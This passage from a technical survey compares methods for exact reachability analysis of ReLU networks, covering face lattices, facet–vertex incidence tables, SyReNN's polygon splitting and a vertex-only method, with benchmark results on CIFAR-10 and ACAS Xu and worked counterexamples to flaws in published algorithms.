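*Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* applies face lattices to a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The input set varies the three colour values of a single pixel, so it is a three-dimensional box. Changes of up to 0.02 in each value produced 42,931 pieces in 49 seconds, and changes of up to 0.10 produced 2,722,864 pieces in 2,930 seconds. The larger box has 125 times the volume of the smaller one and produced 63 times as many pieces. In a comparison on 100 images, the exact star method ran out of memory on a 128 GB machine for changes of 0.05 or more, while the face-lattice method finished every image within the one-hour limit.

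The network also has pooling layers, which output the largest of four numbers. This function has four linear pieces, one for each number that can be the largest. The method first cuts the polytope according to whether $x_1$ or $x_2$ is larger, then compares the larger one with $x_3$, and the larger of those with $x_4$, cutting again at each comparison. This can produce eight parts instead of four, because the inputs for which $x_4$ is the largest are divided by earlier comparisons that don't affect the output. The result is still exact, but later layers process up to twice as many pieces for each pooling operation.

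### The number of faces

Yang and colleagues note that face lattices become complicated for high-dimensional polytopes. For example, the cube $[-1,1]^d$ has $3^d$ faces, because each coordinate on a face is either fixed at −1, fixed at 1 or free. A face with $k$ free coordinates contains $2k$ faces of the next lower dimension, so the lattice has $2d \cdot 3^{d-1}$ links between faces that differ by one dimension.

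| Dimension | Vertices | Edges | Faces | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 27 | 54 |
| 5 | 32 | 80 | 243 | 810 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,120 | 59,049 | 393,660 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10,485,760 | about 3.5 billion | about 46 billion |

The face lattice of a five-dimensional cube has 243 faces, few enough to update for millions of pieces. In 20 dimensions, the cube's lattice is too large for an ordinary computer's memory, although its vertices and edges still fit.

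A polytope's face lattice can be exponentially larger than its lists of vertices and inequalities combined. For example, a 20-dimensional simplex has only 21 vertices and 21 facets, but every non-empty set of its vertices forms a face, so it has 2,097,151 non-empty faces.

Most of these faces aren't needed to describe the halves after a cut. A method needs the edges that cross the cut to compute the new vertices, and the two-dimensional faces to find the new edges. Faces of intermediate dimension only connect these lower-dimensional faces to the facets.

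### Storing which vertices lie on which facets

In 2021, members of the same group introduced facet–vertex incidence, a smaller structure which they also use in their tool Veritex. It is a table that records only which vertices lie on which facets. For the 5-dimensional cube, the table has 160 entries, because each of the 32 vertices lies on five facets, while the face lattice has 243 faces and 810 links. For the 20-dimensional cube, the table has about 21 million entries, while the lattice has 46 billion links.

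The table determines the edges, because two vertices of a simple $d$-dimensional polytope share an edge exactly when they have $d-1$ facets in common. The method never projects the pieces in the input space, so they stay simple if the input set is simple and no hyperplane passes through a vertex. Counting shared facets is therefore enough for almost all weights. Otherwise, the method needs the combinatorial test or the rank test.

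The table is easy to update after a cut. Each new vertex lies on the $d-1$ facets that contain its edge and on the new facet made by the activation hyperplane. For example, cutting the 5-dimensional cube with $z_1 = 0$ puts a new vertex (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) on the edge from (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) to (−1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The vertex's row in the table contains the four facets $z_2 = 1$ to $z_5 = 1$ and the new facet.

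The table also shows which old facets disappear. A facet remains in the active half exactly when at least one of its vertices is positive. In the cube, all vertices of the facet $z_1 = -1$ are negative, so it disappears from the active half, which again has 10 facets. Checking the signs in the table is enough to find this redundancy, whereas a method that stores only inequalities would need linear programs.

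Finding edges by comparing pairs of vertices can take longer than updating a lattice, even though the structure is smaller. Cutting a 10-dimensional cube through the middle leaves 512 vertices on each side, which makes 262,144 pairs with opposite signs, while the lattice has only 59,049 faces. Most comparisons can be avoided by entering each vertex in a list $d$ times, each time leaving out a different one of its $d$ facets. Two vertices share an edge exactly when they each have an entry with the same $d-1$ facets. For the 5-dimensional cube, the 160 entries match up into the 80 edges. With a hash table, this matching takes time proportional to the size of the incidence table.

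### Polygons

If the input set is two-dimensional, keeping the corners in order is enough to know every edge. Sotoudeh and Thakur built SyReNN for this case. It stores each piece as a polygon in the input space and processes the network one layer at a time:

1. It takes a polygon from a queue and evaluates the layer's neurons at the corners.
2. If no neuron has both positive and negative values there, the layer is affine on the polygon, and the program moves it to the list of finished pieces.
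3. Otherwise, it picks one neuron with both signs, cuts the polygon along that neuron's line and returns both parts to the queue.

(The pseudocode finds the crossed edges by looking for the last corner on each side of the line. This works only if the list starts with the first corner of one side. If the signs in a triangle are plus, minus, plus, it picks an edge that the line does not cross.)

Polygons also have few corners on average. A cut that crosses two edges creates two points, each of which becomes a corner of both parts, so the cut adds one polygon and four corners to the totals. A cut through an existing corner adds fewer than four corners. If the input set is a square, the average number of corners per polygon therefore never exceeds 4, no matter how many layers the network has. A list of inequalities would be no shorter, and using it would also require solving linear programs.

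The 2019 paper by Sotoudeh and Thakur, which introduced the method, contains an example with three inputs and four hidden neurons. The input set is a square with $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 3, and $x_3 = 0$. The inputs of the neurons are

$$-x_1 + \tfrac14 x_2 + 1, \quad x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 - 1, \quad x_2 - 1, \quad \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 - 5.$$

The last neuron is inactive on the whole square. The lines of the other three cross the square and meet at three points. Two of these, (1.25, 1) and (0.5, 1), lie inside the square, and the third, (1, 0), lies on its border. The lines therefore cut the square into 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 pieces, which have 23 corners in total, an average of 3.8 per piece.

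For a layer that cuts no polygons, the running time is proportional to the number of polygons times the number of corners. Sotoudeh and Thakur give an exponential worst case, in which every line cuts every polygon, but report that they did not encounter it in practice. Exponential growth requires many layers, since the lines of 50 neurons in a single layer divide a polygon into at most 1,276 parts.

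Once the pieces are known, one can answer several questions by evaluating the network at their corners. To prove that all outputs lie in a polytope $Y$, it is enough to check the outputs at the corners of every piece, since the network is affine on each piece and $Y$ is convex. On the ACAS Xu networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur varied the position of the other aircraft and drew the exact borders between the advisories in seconds. In one picture, the network recommends a weak left turn when the other aircraft is in a band of positions behind and to the left, so the turn is towards that aircraft. They later used the pieces to change the network's weights so that it would recommend a weak right turn instead.

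They also checked three controllers trained by reinforcement learning, including one that balances a pendulum, and did so over several time steps. Within the same time limit, their method verified significantly more steps than Reluplex, which they attribute partly to reusing the results of earlier steps. It also found that one controller violated its safety property.

The restriction to two dimensions seriously limits verification. A picture of the ACAS Xu advisories fixes three of the five inputs, so it can reveal a dangerous recommendation but cannot rule one out at other speeds or headings.

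### Storing only vertices

Zago and colleagues store neither faces nor facets, so their method finds the edges of every polytope again in each layer by testing the midpoints of pairs of vertices. They tested it on property 1 of ACAS Xu, with a limit of 24 hours per network, on a machine with 40 processors. Their exact method finished 43 of the 45 networks, while ExactReach finished none. Two approximate methods, MaxSens and Ai2, finished all 45 but returned a false violation for every network because their reachable sets were too large.

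The comparison with other verifiers is less informative. Reluplex did not finish any network within 24 hours when Zago and colleagues ran it, but it finished 28 networks within five hours each when Yang and colleagues did. The difference may be because Zago and colleagues used a Julia package that reimplements the competing methods. Face lattices finished all 45 networks in less than nine hours in total.

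They also compared the exact method with an approximation that replaces the union of polytopes after each layer with its convex hull. The results for the first layers of one network show why the approximation turned out to be slower:

| Entering layer | Polytopes (exact) | Vertices (exact) | Vertices of the single hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | 42 | 580 | 323 |
| 3 | 149 | 2,502 | 313,286 |

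The hull entering the third layer has about 49 billion pairs of vertices to test for edges. The 149 separate polytopes average 17 vertices each, so they contain only about 20,000 pairs in total. Merging the polytopes in small groups gave results in between, with 21,977 vertices for groups of two and 85,404 for groups of four. (The paper's table has these two the wrong way round, since merging 42 polytopes in pairs gives 21, not 11.) Approximation is usually meant to save time when polytopes are stored as inequalities, but merging polytopes stored as vertices can take more time than it saves.

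The exact method, however, is not exact as printed. As the cube $[-1,1]^3$ showed, it can miss vertices that lie neither on an original edge nor at the origin. A flat polytope shows that the problem is worse in wide layers. Let the inputs of three neurons fill the triangle with corners

$$(2, -1, 1), \quad (-1, 2, 1), \quad (-1, -1, 1).$$

The third neuron is always active. All three neurons are active on the smaller triangle with corners (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The algorithm finds (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) on an edge of the original triangle. It does not find (0, 0, 1), which lies in the interior, and it does not add the origin, because the third coordinate is 1 everywhere on the triangle. It therefore returns a line segment for this part instead of a triangle. The layer can output (0.25, 0.25, 1), which the computed set does not contain. That set consists of three line segments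 and has no area.

In a layer of 50 neurons, checking for the origin almost never helps, because a five-dimensional piece lies in a five-dimensional affine hull that does not contain the origin for almost all weights. Whenever two activation hyperplanes meet inside such a piece, the parts on either side of them share vertices that are not on any original edge, and the algorithm misses those vertices.

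Zago and colleagues' proof of exactness does not close this gap, because they rely on the faulty induction described earlier and assume that the list of vertices is complete.

The paper's vertex counts also suggest that the algorithm loses some vertices. The convex hull entering the second layer has 323 vertices, of which at most 32 come from corners of the input box, so at least 291 are crossing points. In the exact method, every crossing point should belong to at least two polytopes, so there should be at least 32 + 2 × 291 = 614 stored vertices, but the paper reports 580. Rounding is a likely cause, since the algorithm assigns a crossing point to both sides only if the relevant coordinate is exactly zero. If rounding makes that coordinate slightly positive or negative, the point goes to only one side, and the polytope on the other side loses a vertex.

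The 43 verdicts nevertheless agree with the results from face lattices, ReluVal and Marabou, which all verified property 1 on all 45 networks.
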